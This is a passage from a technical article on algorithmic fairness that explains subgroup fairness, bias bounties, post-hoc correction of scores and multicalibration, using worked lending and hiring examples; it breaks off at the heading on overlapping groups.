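Kearns and colleagues tested the simpler version on records of 1,994 American communities, predicting which had high rates of violent crime. They sought equal false positive rates across all groups that can be defined by a weighted sum of 18 mostly race-related attributes. The results ranged from a 12% error rate with a weighted gap of 0.025 to a 21% error rate with no gap that the auditor could find. Predicting low crime everywhere would have given a 30% error rate. Most runs took about 6,000 rounds to converge. The auditor used linear regression, so it may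 have missed some groups, and the researchers measured both errors and gaps on the training data.

### What still has to be fixed beforehand

In this game, the auditor picks groups after seeing each classifier, but only from a collection that someone has already chosen. Kearns and colleagues avoid Theorem 2 by defining groups only in terms of protected attributes, such as sex and race.

Suppose the employer hires the 20 most experienced people from each of the four cells. If a group can combine several cells, sex and region define 15 groups, and the hiring rate is 20% in all of them. The group made up of hired women and rejected men still lacks parity, but it is not in the collection because sex and region cannot define it.

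Suppose somebody then adds experience to the list of attributes, and the employer hired exactly the applicants with at least five years of it. This group is 20% of applicants, and its hiring rate is 100% against 20% overall, so the weighted gap is $0.2\times0.8=0.16$. To bring the group's rate down to the average, the employer would have to stop favouring experience. If every useful feature can define a group, requiring equal rates leaves almost nothing to base decisions on.

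The organisation has to decide which attributes can define a group and how they can be combined, but it can leave open which groups will need a correction. Weighted sums of 18 attributes are convenient for an algorithm, but according to *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (2025), they are harder to interpret and less suitable for real applications than plain intersections. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) uses intersections, such as white women over 60. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) reduces the computation needed for training by using a single adversary, a second model that detects differences between groups, however many sets of groups there are, but the organisation still has to select those sets before training.

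### Adding groups one at a time

*An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) proposes paying people who find groups on which a classifier makes avoidable errors, much as software companies pay outsiders who report security flaws. The groups do not have to come from a collection chosen in advance.

A submission consists of a rule $g$ that says who is in the group and a model $h$ that makes fewer errors about them than the current classifier $f$. Participants have to supply a rule because they could otherwise cherry-pick a few people whom the classifier got wrong. They have to supply a better model because some groups, such as blurry photographs in face recognition, may be impossible to classify well. The organisation accepts the submission if

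$$P(g)\,\bigl[\mathrm{err}(f\mid g)-\mathrm{err}(h\mid g)\bigr]\;\ge\;\varepsilon .$$

It then uses $h$ for members of the group and $f$ for everyone else. Predictions outside the group don't change, so the overall error rate falls by exactly the quantity on the left. If the error rate starts at 20% and $\varepsilon$ is 0.005, there can be at most $0.2/0.005=40$ updates before it reaches zero. The final classifier is a list of at most 40 questions ("Is this person in group $g$?"), and the first yes determines which model to use.

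Groups can overlap, so a later update can harm an earlier group. Suppose a lender's model misclassifies 200 of 1,000 applicants. One participant submits a better model for applicants under 25, and another then submits one for the self-employed. Fifty applicants are in both groups.

| Errors | All (1,000) | Under 25 (100) | Self-employed (200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 200 | 40 | 60 |
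| After the update for under-25s | 180 | 20 | 50 |
| After the update for the self-employed | 155 | 26 | 25 |
| After the repair | 149 | 20 | 19 |

The model for the self-employed is better for that group as a whole but worse for its younger members, so errors about under-25s rise from 20 to 26. The algorithm keeps every earlier version of the classifier and checks whether any of them did better on a group that already has an accepted update. The version after the first update did better on under-25s, so the algorithm adds a question at the top of the list that sends under-25s back to that version. This repair also reduces errors about the self-employed, because errors about their younger members fall from 16 to 10.

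A repair has to pass the same test as any other submission, so every accepted repair lowers the overall error rate and counts towards the limit of 40. This one removes 6 errors in 1,000, just above the threshold of 5. If it had removed only 4, the algorithm would have rejected it and left the under-25s slightly worse off. Globus-Harris and colleagues guarantee that a group's error rate never rises more than $\varepsilon/P(g)$ above its previous best. The maximum rise is 5 percentage points for the under-25s, who are a tenth of the applicants, but 25 points for a group that makes up 2%.

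Organisations can only estimate error rates from data, so the algorithm accepts a submission when the measured improvement is at least $\tfrac34\varepsilon$, and the maximum number of updates becomes $2/\varepsilon$. The data required grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, but also with $1/\varepsilon^3$. With 10,000 submissions and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the guarantee requires data on more than 800 million people. In smaller bounties, an accepted update may fit chance patterns in the sample.

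### Why fewer errors are compatible and equal errors are not

A threshold on the Bayes-optimal score makes the best decision for each person separately, so it makes the fewest expected errors both overall and in every group, including groups that nobody has named yet. Every accepted submission brings the classifier closer to this rule. Protecting a new group may require more data or a better model, but it never requires making more errors about another group.

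Equal rates depend on comparisons between groups. In the hiring example, equal treatment of women and men in the north broke parity by sex overall, although nobody had changed anything in the south. There is also nothing like the steady fall in overall error to limit the number of corrections. An equality constraint usually increases the overall error rate, and by Theorem 2 no useful classifier satisfies the constraint in every group. (Multicalibration, which requires calibration inside every group of a large collection, avoids the conflict because the Bayes-optimal score satisfies it.)

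The organisation can add groups later, but it has no guarantee of equality between them. The lender in the first section, with its shared threshold of 0.5, makes 28 errors per 100 applicants in each group. Nobody who knows only the scores and the groups can do better, so no bounty submission would succeed. Yet 84% of the people in group 1 who would repay get loans, compared with 53% in group 2. Applicants in group 2 could reasonably call this unfair, but they could not use the bounty to change it.

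A bounty can undo a fairness correction. This lender's correction for statistical parity added 8 errors among 200 applicants, so anyone could then submit the original classifier as a model that is 4 percentage points more accurate for the group of all applicants. A lender that wants both a bounty and parity should run the bounty on the score, using a measure such as squared error, and recompute the correction whenever the score changes.

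Globus-Harris and colleagues defend the choice by comparing it with equal error rates. If a rule gives every group the same error rate, the rule with the fewest errors has a rate at least as low in each group. Requiring equality therefore can't reduce any group's errors and may increase them. This argument is strong for uses like medical diagnosis, where everyone wants an accurate answer. It is weaker for loans and jobs, because people also care who gets them, and because two groups with the same error rate can face different errors, with mostly wrongful rejections in one and mostly wrongful acceptances in the other.

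Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues (2024) add in *Diversified Ensembling* that if even the best possible model makes many more errors about one group, it may be better to collect more informative features about that group than to impose equal error rates. A bounty can help identify such groups, since a group whose error rate stays high despite many attempts to lower it probably needs better data. But a bounty cannot detect problems caused by an unrepresentative dataset, because it tests submissions on the same kind of data.

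### Bias bounties in practice

In the 2022 paper, Globus-Harris and colleagues started with a deliberately crude model and added decision trees for up to 11 demographic groups in American census data. Once a group had been added, its error rate on the test data did not rise, though this often required repairs. Groups not yet added had no such protection. When predicting incomes in Oregon, the error rate for Native Americans rose after updates for young and middle-aged people, before anybody had submitted a model for Native Americans.

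The order of submissions also mattered. When predicting employment in New York, the algorithm accepted the updates for men and for women in one order but rejected both in another. The final overall error rate was almost the same for both orders, but the error rate for black people differed by 6.5 percentage points. If an organisation adds groups one at a time, the order can therefore affect who benefits.

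In a small trial with 83 students, one of the most successful teams reduced the error rate from 28.0% to 16.7% with 15 updates. The first two updates, separate models for men and women, brought it down to 17.0%. Later updates were for narrower groups, such as real estate agents or retail supervisors, and the last group contained fewer than one person in a thousand. Teams that combined their own judgement with automated searches did better than those that relied on algorithms alone.

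In the larger 2024 trial, students in 45 teams spent about a month predicting incomes in the southern United States, using records of 485,906 people. They made 6,914 submissions, almost half from one team that automated the process. Only 20 updates, from 11 teams, were accepted into the shared model. The final model was more accurate than any team's own model, but its squared error was only about 0.01% lower than the best team's. Rerunning the competition with a higher acceptance threshold led to worse performance, and a lower one led to overfitting. The trial shows that updates and repairs work with many participants, but gives little reason to expect large gains when the starting model is already good.

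Christopher Tosh and Daniel Hsu independently found the same way of updating a classifier in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning* (2021), but their method starts from a fixed set of groups. *ShakyPrepend* (Zhang, Hsu and Balakrishnan, 2026) improves their method by adding random noise to the acceptance test, so that no single record has much influence on which updates pass. Ignoring logarithmic factors, 32 times as much data reduces the guaranteed excess error to a quarter, instead of a little under a third. The guarantee is weaker for smaller groups, and the algorithm needs a complete list of groups and candidate models in advance. In a simulation with 120 training points and groups of very unequal size, ShakyPrepend beat the original method, and a version without noise did better still. Unlike the original, both versions take group size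 into account when deciding whether to stop.

The bounties that organisations have run for the public are much simpler. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) found five programmes, all run by American organisations as contests with deadlines. Total prizes ranged from $7,000 to $24,000. Twitter ran the first in 2021, giving participants a week to find harms in its image-cropping tool and having four judges score the written reports. Reports scored higher if the harm affected more people, and the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy organisation, objected that this discouraged participants from looking for harms to small groups such as trans people. The automated scheme has the same weakness, because its test for accepting a submission multiplies the improvement by the size of the group. With $\varepsilon=0.005$, it would reject even a perfect model for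 a group that makes up 0.4% of the population.

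## What information must a model keep for a later choice of criterion?

An organisation that wants to choose its fairness criterion after training a classifier should keep an accurate score for each person and a record of their group. With these, it can find the best classifier for any criterion that compares decisions and outcomes between those groups. If it keeps only yes and no decisions, or removes information beforehand to make its data fair, it may no longer be able to make decisions that are both fair and accurate.

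### Correcting decisions without a score

*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) gives a case in which correcting the most accurate decisions produces a classifier no better than a coin toss. For example, suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants, split equally between two groups. In each group, 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters pass the lender's credit check.

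| Group | Credit check | Applicants | Would repay | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass | 370 | 360 | 0.97 |
| 1 | Fail | 130 | 90 | 0.69 |
| 2 | Pass | 130 | 40 | 0.31 |
| 2 | Fail | 370 | 10 | 0.03 |

The rule with the fewest errors accepts everyone in group 1 and no one in group 2, and it makes 100 errors. It ignores the credit check because most people in group 1 repay even if they fail it, and most people in group 2 default even if they pass.

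Suppose the lender keeps only these decisions and then wants equalized odds. Everyone in a group has the same decision, so the lender can only run a lottery within each group. A lottery accepts repayers and defaulters at the same rate, and equalized odds requires the chance of acceptance to be the same in both groups, so the lender makes 500 errors whatever chance it picks. Following the credit check would have satisfied equalized odds with 200 errors.

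In the general construction, group membership predicts the outcome with error rate $\varepsilon$, and the other feature predicts it with error rate $2\varepsilon$. The corrected decisions are wrong half the time, however small $\varepsilon$ is, while the best fair rule is wrong at most $2\varepsilon$ of the time. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the error rates are 50% for the corrected decisions and at most 2% for the best fair rule.

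Correcting decisions that are already nearly fair adds little error. Woodworth and colleagues prove that if the true and false positive rates each differ between two groups by at most $\alpha$, a correction can equalise them exactly while adding at most $\alpha$ to the error rate. The correction gives both groups the lower of the two true positive rates and the higher of the two false positive rates. Lotteries can achieve this as long as the decisions are no worse than chance. In the lender's case the rates differ by 100 percentage points, so the guarantee puts no useful limit on the added error.

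Woodworth and colleagues concluded that fairness has to be part of training. They proposed training under an approximate fairness constraint and then correcting the trained model on fresh data. However, they proved that finding the best yes/no classifier under equalized odds is computationally hard, so for practical use they replaced equalized odds with a weaker criterion based on correlations.

Alabdulmohsin and Lucic reply that this result assumes the correction can use only yes-or-no predictions, whereas their correction starts from a score. Their reply works for this lender because, with the true probabilities in the table, a threshold of 0.8 for group 1 and 0.2 for group 2 accepts exactly the people who pass the credit check.

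### What makes a score good enough

The reply does not cover another example in the same paper, in which the model does produce a score. In this example, the lender's model may use only one feature. The best model uses the group and gives everyone in group 1 a score of 0.9 and everyone in group 2 a score of 0.1. This score is calibrated, but it does not distinguish between people in the same group, so correcting it for equalized odds again leads to 500 errors. Limiting the size of a model's weights, a common safeguard against overfitting, can have the same effect.

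The training objective can also destroy the information. Support vector machines, a standard type of classifier, minimise the hinge loss. Woodworth and colleagues show that in their example the best possible model under this loss outputs only +1 or −1, so its score contains only the decision. Alabdulmohsin and Lucic accept a support vector machine's output as a score if it rises with the estimated probability, but the hinge loss does not guarantee that it does.

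The Bayes-optimal score avoids all these problems, as Hardt and colleagues prove. Given any fair classifier, we can decide each applicant's case by applying the classifier to the features of a random stand-in with the same score and group. The applicant and the stand-in have the same chance of repaying, so this procedure accepts the same share of repayers and the same share of defaulters in each group as the original classifier. It therefore has the same error rate and satisfies the same criterion, but it needs only the applicant's score and group.

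Real scores only approximate the Bayes-optimal score. To measure the error, Hardt and colleagues divide people by group and true outcome, which gives four cells for two groups. In each cell, they compare the share of people above a threshold under the two scores. If $d$ is the largest difference in any cell at any threshold, the best correction of the real score has an expected loss at most $2\sqrt2\,d$ above the optimum. With a difference of one percentage point, accuracy is therefore at most about 2.8 percentage points below the optimum.

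This standard is lenient about individuals, because two people in the same cell can swap scores without affecting $d$, but it is strict about groups. A score that is wrong by 0.5 for everyone in a group that makes up 2% of the population may be useless within that group, even though the error adds only 0.01 to the score's average distance from the true probabilities.

The one-feature model shows the same difference. Its scores are on average only 0.11 from the true probabilities, but all of group 1's defaulters score above 0.8, compared with 20% under the Bayes-optimal score. So $d$ is 0.8 and the bound gives no guarantee. Alabdulmohsin and Lucic's error bound uses the average distance, but it covers only statistical parity, which does not depend on outcomes. The one-feature model does much less harm for parity, with 500 errors compared with 427 for the best correction of the true probabilities.

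Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025) draw on earlier theory in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* to list the probabilities an organisation needs if it has to estimate people's groups. Statistical parity requires each person's chance of a positive outcome and their chance of belonging to each group, while equalized odds requires their chance of each combination of group and outcome.

Separate probabilities of repayment and group membership are not enough for equalized odds. Suppose that among people with a certain record, half repay and half are women. If only the women repay, accepting these people raises the true positive rate for women and the false positive rate for men. If the women and men repay equally often, accepting them raises both rates for both sexes.

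### Making data fair before anyone knows the task

In 2013, Richard Zemel and colleagues proposed that a trusted organisation transform its data once into a "fair representation" by removing the information that makes discrimination possible. Anybody could then train a fair classifier on the transformed data, for any purpose.

Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, prove that no useful representation can guarantee this. Statistical parity can fail because the population can change. Any classifier that does not give everyone the same decision must accept some person in one group and reject some person in the other. If half the population were like the first person and half like the second, one group's acceptance rate would be 100% and the other's would be zero. The argument resembles the proof of Theorem 2, except that it changes who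 applies instead of which applicants are compared.

A milder change can also break parity. Suppose a representation records only whether someone has a long or a short work history, and half the women and half the men in the original data have a long one. Every classifier that uses only this representation then satisfies parity on that data. If 80% of the women and 40% of the men who apply for a new job have long histories, an employer who hires everyone with a long history has a gap of 40 percentage points between the hiring rates for women and men.

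Lechner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a training set of 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from another, and a bank branch with 80 and 37 applicants. The example is slightly misleading, because changing the relative size of the groups does not change their acceptance rates. Parity fails when the mix of people within a group changes, and the size of the failure depends on how much the mix changes. If new applicants replace 5% of each group, each acceptance rate moves by at most 5 percentage points, and the gap between the rates by at most 10.

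A post-hoc correction has the same problem, but the organisation can monitor the gap and compute a new correction. Narla tested one such monitor on simulated data. At each check, it adds any excess of the gap over 11 percentage points to a running total, and it raises an alert when the total passes 10 points, so it can detect a slow drift.

Equalized odds is harder to guarantee, even if the population never changes, because it depends on the outcome that each task predicts. Suppose one user wants to predict who will repay a loan and another wants to predict who will stay in a job. If a representation allows perfect predictions of both, the guarantee must also cover classifiers that use the job prediction to decide who gets a loan, or the loan prediction to decide who gets hired.

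Suppose that of 100 people in group 1, 40 will repay and stay, 20 will repay and leave, 10 will default and stay, and 30 will default and leave. Lending to those who will stay accepts 40 of the 60 repayers and 10 of the 40 defaulters, so equalized odds requires the same proportions in group 2. Hiring those who will repay accepts 40 of the 50 who will stay, and group 2 must match this proportion too. Group 2 can match all three proportions only if it has the same 40:20:10:30 split. If the groups have different base rates for either outcome, no representation can meet all the requirements.

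The theorem as printed needs an exception for tasks that are exact opposites, such as predicting who will repay and predicting who will default. A representation that reveals only whether someone will repay is enough to predict both perfectly, and every classifier based on it satisfies equalized odds.

Earlier papers reported success with fair representations because the designers already had the population on which they would measure fairness and, for criteria like equalized odds, the true outcomes for the task. *Fair Representation* (2021) offers a partial solution by guaranteeing approximate fairness on several criteria for unknown tasks. It satisfies all of them exactly only when the base rates are equal, which is also an exception in Lechner and colleagues' theorem.

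Whether an organisation should remove information also depends on who will use the data. Lechner and colleagues prove that an extra feature can only add opportunities for somebody trying to discriminate. Two features that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose each person has a random code of 0 or 1, and a second code that matches the first for women and differs for men. Neither code alone reveals anyone's sex, but together they reveal everyone's. An extra feature can likewise only add good options for somebody trying to be fair. An organisation that will compute its own correction therefore has reason to keep the information, while one that gives its data to strangers has reason to remove some of it.

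### Models with no single use

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns from huge amounts of text and can do anything from screening job applications to editing emails. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, argue that no such model can be fair in general. Their main argument about group fairness has three steps:

1. A group fairness criterion compares rates within a particular population, such as applicants for loans in one region. A general-purpose model has no single population, and Lechner and colleagues showed that fairness in one does not carry over to all others.
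2. Different uses require different sensitive attributes. A lender should perhaps ignore sex, but a doctor may need to consider it, and somebody writing an email about a conflict at work may need to mention it.
3. Removing every attribute that could be sensitive in some use would leave the model with too little information to be useful. Removing each one only where appropriate would require changes more precise than current methods can make.

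They also argue that developers cannot simply hide sensitive attributes from the model, because ordinary text is full of them. In their example, a story mentions a childhood in Portugal to explain why Alice found a trip to South America easy, and deleting the country would remove the explanation. Models can often infer an attribute even if the text never mentions it.

Two models that are each fair can form an unfair system when combined. Suppose two tests each pass 50 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men. If the same women pass both tests but different men pass each one, an employer who requires applicants to pass both will hire 50 women and no men.

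These arguments make a universal guarantee implausible but do not prove it impossible. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop their claims mathematically and that new definitions of fairness might avoid the difficulties. They recommend evaluating models in particular contexts. They also leave open whether an organisation can correct a model's decisions once it knows the use, the population and the criterion. Such a correction would require the model to provide enough information, but not to be fair beforehand.

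Xian and colleagues tested this on five datasets with GPT-4o, whose internals are not public, and three open models. For each person, they asked the model for the probability of the outcome and then, for each possible outcome, the probability of belonging to each group. One question was, in effect, "If this person earns more than $50,000, what is their race?" They adjusted the answers using data on people whose outcomes and groups were known, and then applied standard fairness algorithms without changing the language model. This gave better trade-offs between accuracy and fairness than the model's predictions without a fairness algorithm.

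Leaving out the questions about group membership usually made the results worse. In a test that classified biographies by occupation, leaving them out made little difference, because the probabilities of the 28 occupations already predicted a person's sex with 88% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for women and men). It also did no harm on the COMPAS data, where the models' answers predicted race poorly.

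The method reduces each person to a few numbers, four in one census task. With fewer than 1,000 training examples, fair classifiers trained on these four numbers performed better than those trained on the original 97 columns of census data or the thousands of numbers inside an open model. With more examples, their performance levelled off, and the classifiers trained on census data overtook them, followed by those trained on the model's internal numbers. The reduction to four numbers had evidently discarded information that classifiers could have used with more training data.

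Other recent work supports the advice to test particular uses. *Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services* (2025) notes that strict group fairness would require identical answers for all library users, although a librarian might reasonably write more formally to a professor than to a student. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) examined models that grade call-centre staff. It measured how often judgements flipped and how far scores moved when details about a person changed. Rewording the instructions reduced the disparities but did not eliminate them. *SMITE* (2025) aims to improve group fairness by choosing which examples to include in a model's instructions. One stated limitation is that it may not work for individual fairness without modification.

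General tests can be uninformative. In *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026), most models correctly answered "unknown" when a question did not give enough information. The differences between groups were close to zero, mainly because the models made so few choices that could favour anyone.

The claim that existing definitions of fairness cannot extend to language models looks too strong, at least for measurement. *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (2025) defines a form of group fairness for long written answers. The method breaks answers into individual claims and tests whether answers given to different groups differ more than answers given to the same group. It can detect a disparity in answers to the questions tested, but it cannot guarantee fairness in other uses.

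### Is it better to train with constraints?

Woodworth and colleagues' examples show that constrained training can beat correction, but not how often it does. Cruz and Hardt looked for such cases in real data. They thought earlier comparisons had been biased against correction in two ways. The competing methods often started from different models, so a better result could just reflect a better score. Researchers also usually corrected models to exact equality, while allowing a gap for the constrained methods in the same comparison.

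Cruz and Hardt introduced "unprocessing" to separate the score from the constraint. They take a model trained to be fair and choose new thresholds for each group only to maximise accuracy. In the lender example, the rule that follows the credit check makes 200 errors. If each person's group is also known, unprocessing turns it back into the rule that accepts everyone in group 1 and nobody else, which makes 100 errors. The credit-check rule can't be recovered from that rule's decisions, because they don't depend on the credit check.

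They tested 20 methods, combining four standard types of model with five fairness methods where possible. For each dataset, they trained every method with 50 random settings, giving 1,000 models. They then picked the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing, regardless of fairness, and corrected it for equalized odds at every tolerance in steps of one percentage point. In total, they trained 11,000 models across 11 evaluations, using census and medical survey datasets of 49,000 to 2.3 million records.

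In every evaluation, the corrected model matched or beat all the others at every tolerance, within the margin of error. Correction was also faster, since one of the stronger constrained methods took about ten times as long to train as an ordinary model. But in three of the five main census tasks, the best score came from a model that had used a fairness method before or during training. Those methods helped by producing a more accurate score, which correction then used more effectively.

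Cruz and Hardt suggest that Woodworth's examples did not appear in their study because modern methods for tabular data produce scores close to the true probabilities. Their study covers only equalized odds. For statistical parity, Alabdulmohsin and Lucic had already compared their Randomized Threshold Optimizer with constrained training on two tabular datasets. The optimizer was at least as accurate in seven of eight comparisons, though no difference exceeded 1.2 percentage points.

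Later evidence is less consistent. In tests of a software package, *FairML* (2024) found that combining constrained training with correction worked better than correction alone. The package's constrained methods use logistic regression and support vector machines, and these restricted models may be less able to approximate the true probabilities. Narla reported failures with small groups and overfitted thresholds but did not test constrained training, so those failures do not show that it would have done better. Cruz and Hardt reduced the risk of overfitting by choosing their thresholds on separate data.

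It is less certain whether this holds for images and text, which Cruz and Hardt did not test. Alabdulmohsin and Lucic ran 768 experiments with 16 image-recognition networks. After correction for statistical parity, larger networks and those pretrained on more images tended to make fewer errors. This fits the theory that better scores lead to better corrections, but the experiments did not compare correction with constrained training.

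## Can one model serve fairness constraints chosen later?

One score can serve fairness criteria, tolerances and business goals chosen after training, provided that the organisation knew the groups when it trained the score. The Bayes-optimal score would serve any later choice, but nobody can learn it exactly, so researchers have looked for weaker properties, chiefly multicalibration, that a score can be trained to satisfy with a manageable number of records.

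### Calibration inside many groups at once

A score is multicalibrated if it is calibrated inside every group of a large collection listed beforehand. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced the idea in 2018. Suppose a lender gives all of its 400 applicants a score of 0.5, and the following numbers would repay:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| North | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| South | 30 of 100 | 70 of 100 |

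Half of each group (women, men, northerners and southerners) would repay, so the score is calibrated in all four. If the list also includes women in the north, the score is not calibrated for every group on it, because 70% of those women would repay.

The standard algorithm finds a group and a score value where the average outcome differs from the score, shifts those people's scores to match the average outcome, and repeats. Here it raises the score for women in the north to 0.7. The only women still at 0.5 are then those in the south, of whom 30% would repay, so the algorithm lowers their score to 0.3. It then corrects the men's scores in the same way. Each shift reduces the score's squared error, so the process has to stop.

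To measure how far a score $R$ is from multicalibration, let $c(x)$ be 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else. The score is multicalibrated up to an error of $\alpha$ if every $c$ in the collection satisfies

$$\sum_v \Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-v)\,c(X)\,\mathbf 1\{R(X)=v\}\big]\Big| \le \alpha .$$

Each term is the share of the population that is in the group and has score $v$, times the gap between those people's average outcome and $v$. O'Neill and Costello point out that the guarantee covers only groups that somebody specified beforehand or that the algorithm's search flagged.

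Multiaccuracy is a weaker property that requires each group's average score to match its average outcome, but not at every score value. Calibrated multiaccuracy also requires the scores to be calibrated over the whole population.

### One score for many goals

An omnipredictor is one score that can be turned, without retraining, into near-optimal decisions for many goals named later. "Near-optimal" is relative to a benchmark, a set of decision rules that the organisation picks in advance, such as all scorecards with at most ten entries. Each goal is a loss function, which assigns a penalty to each combination of decision and outcome. To decide about each person, the organisation treats the score as the true probability and picks the decision with the lowest expected loss. For every loss function in a given family, the average loss from these decisions must be at most $\varepsilon$ higher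 than that of the best benchmark rule for that function.

A lender uses a score in this way when it moves the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 because defaults have become more expensive. Gopalan and colleagues, who introduced omnipredictors, proved in 2022 that a multicalibrated score is an omnipredictor for all convex losses that do not change too sharply. In their result, benchmark rules replace the groups in the formula above. At each score value, the score must be right on average among the people each benchmark rule would accept.

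### Adding constraints after training

An omnipredictor handles each person separately, but a budget or a fairness constraint links people's decisions. Hu and colleagues therefore simulate the whole population's outcomes, in five steps:

1. Before training, the organisation lists the groups, with each person in exactly one of them, and chooses the benchmark rules. It then trains the score on records with known outcomes.
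2. When somebody names a goal and constraints, the organisation takes a sample of people from the same population. It does not need their outcomes. It counts how many people fall into each cell, where a cell is a combination of a group and a score value.
3. It simulates outcomes by supposing that a share $v$ of the people with score $v$ turn out positive.
4. It chooses a chance of acceptance for each cell that minimises the loss in the simulated population while meeting the constraints there.
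5. It applies these chances to real people.

The lender in the first section had two groups and four score values, so there are eight cells. The table of applicants gave the number of people in each cell who would repay, but a lender with a calibrated score could fill in these numbers before any loan fell due. If 50 people score 0.8, about 40 of them will repay. With $a_v$ and $b_v$ for the chances of acceptance in groups 1 and 2, equal opportunity then requires

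$$\frac{40a_{0.8}+12a_{0.6}+8a_{0.4}+2a_{0.2}}{62}=\frac{8b_{0.8}+12b_{0.6}+8b_{0.4}+10b_{0.2}}{38}.$$

The expected number of errors is also a weighted sum of the eight chances, so this is a small linear program. Its solution is the equal-opportunity correction from the first section. If the lender later prefers statistical parity, it replaces the equation and solves the program again with the same eight counts.

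### What the score must satisfy

Theorem 4.4 of the same paper gives two conditions under which the simulated solution also works on real people. Write $g(x)$ for the group of a person with features $x$, and $\mathcal C$ for the set of benchmark rules. The score must be calibrated in each group,

$$\sum_i\sum_v\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-v)\,\mathbf 1\{g(X)=i,\,R(X)=v\}\big]\Big|\le\frac{\varepsilon}{6},$$

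and multiaccurate in each group for every benchmark rule $c$ in $\mathcal C$,

$$\sum_i\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-R(X))\,c(X)\,\mathbf 1\{g(X)=i\}\big]\Big|\le\frac{\varepsilon}{6}.$$

Now suppose somebody names a loss $f_0$ and constraints $\mathbb{E}[f_j(X,c(X),Y)]\le 0$. Let $\hat c$ be the rule that the organisation finds in the simulated population. Then, on the real population,

$$\mathbb{E}[f_0(X,\hat c(X),Y)]\;\le\;\min_{c}\,\mathbb{E}[f_0(X,c(X),Y)]+\varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}[f_j(X,\hat c(X),Y)]\le\varepsilon,$$

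where the minimum is over the benchmark rules that meet all the constraints. In words, the rule comes within $\varepsilon$ of meeting each constraint, and its loss is at most $\varepsilon$ worse than that of the best benchmark rule that meets them exactly.

The theorem covers losses and constraints that are convex in the decision, depend on a person's features only through the group, and differ between positive and negative outcomes by a linear function of the decision. These include the error rate, squared error, budgets, statistical parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds. Predictive parity also qualifies if the organisation fixes the target share $\rho$ of accepted people who turn out positive, because the constraint is then $\mathbb{E}[(Y-\rho)\,c(X)\,\mathbf 1\{g(X)=i\}]=0$.

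The rule $\hat c$ makes the same decision, or holds the same lottery, for everybody in a cell. The simulation therefore gives the right loss and constraint values for $\hat c$ if the score is calibrated, that is, right on average in each cell. A benchmark rule can treat people in the same cell differently, so calibration alone does not make its simulated results reliable, but multiaccuracy for that rule does. Because everybody in a cell has the same simulated chance of a positive outcome, replacing a benchmark rule's decisions with their average in each cell leaves linear constraints unchanged and cannot increase a convex loss. So some rule based only on groups and scores does at least as well in the simulation as the best benchmark rule.

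More complicated goals require more of the score. For other convex losses and constraints, the score must be multicalibrated for the benchmark rules within each group. For constraints on the whole distribution of decisions, Hu and colleagues require the score to be accurate on average among the people in a group who get the same decision from a benchmark rule.

Like Kearns and colleagues' criterion, the theorem's version of statistical parity weights each gap by the group's share of the population, so it protects small groups poorly. The theorem also doesn't resolve the conflicts between criteria, so if only useless rules meet all the constraints, its guarantee compares $\hat c$ only with those rules.

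Hu and colleagues also address the common complaint that a lender can satisfy group fairness by accepting the wrong members of a disadvantaged group. For example, a lender could meet statistical parity by lending to people who will probably default while refusing those who would repay. Hu and colleagues prove that if the loss is lower when decisions match outcomes, a lender can give people with higher scores at least as good a chance of a loan as others in their group without increasing the loss. This holds for statistical parity and equal opportunity, but not in general for predictive parity, because the best rule for that criterion sometimes has to turn away a group's most qualified applicants.

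### What happens if the groups come too late

Hu and colleagues show with an example that multicalibration over the whole population is not enough. Their population has four equally common types of people. The benchmark is a single rule, and the later constraints fix the acceptance rate at 37.5% for group 1 and 12.5% for group 2. The table shows 800 such people applying for loans.

| Type | Group | People | Would repay | Benchmark accepts | Corrected classifier accepts |
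|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 200 | 100 | 150 | 75 |
| 2 | 2 | 200 | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 1 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 75 |
| 4 | 2 | 200 | 200 | 0 | 25 |

The score is 0.5 for everyone. It is calibrated, because half of the 800 people would repay. It is also multicalibrated for the benchmark rule, which accepts only people of types 1 and 2, half of whom would repay. But the score is wrong within each group, since 25% of group 1 and 75% of group 2 would repay.

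A classifier that uses only the score and the group cannot distinguish type 1 from type 3, or type 2 from type 4, so it has to fill each group's quota at random. It makes 450 errors in expectation, a loss of 0.5625, while the benchmark rule meets the same quotas with 400, a loss of 0.5. The simulation would not reveal the problem, because every rule appears to make 400 errors if everyone's score is 0.5.

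Recalibrating the score within each group, to 0.25 and 0.75, would make the simulation correctly predict 450 errors, but the classifier still could not distinguish the types. The score must also be multiaccurate for the benchmark rule inside each group, and in this population only the true probabilities satisfy both conditions. With those, the lender could accept 150 people of type 1 and 50 of type 4 and make 350 errors, fewer than the benchmark.

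Hu and colleagues' guarantee of accuracy requires an organisation to know the groups before it finishes training the score, whereas Alabdulmohsin's argument requires this only before it computes the correction. In the example, the correction meets the late quotas exactly but results in 50 extra errors. An organisation that learns of new groups can update the score first, but it needs records with outcomes and group membership to do so, while a new criterion for the old groups requires no new outcomes.

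### Overlapping groups

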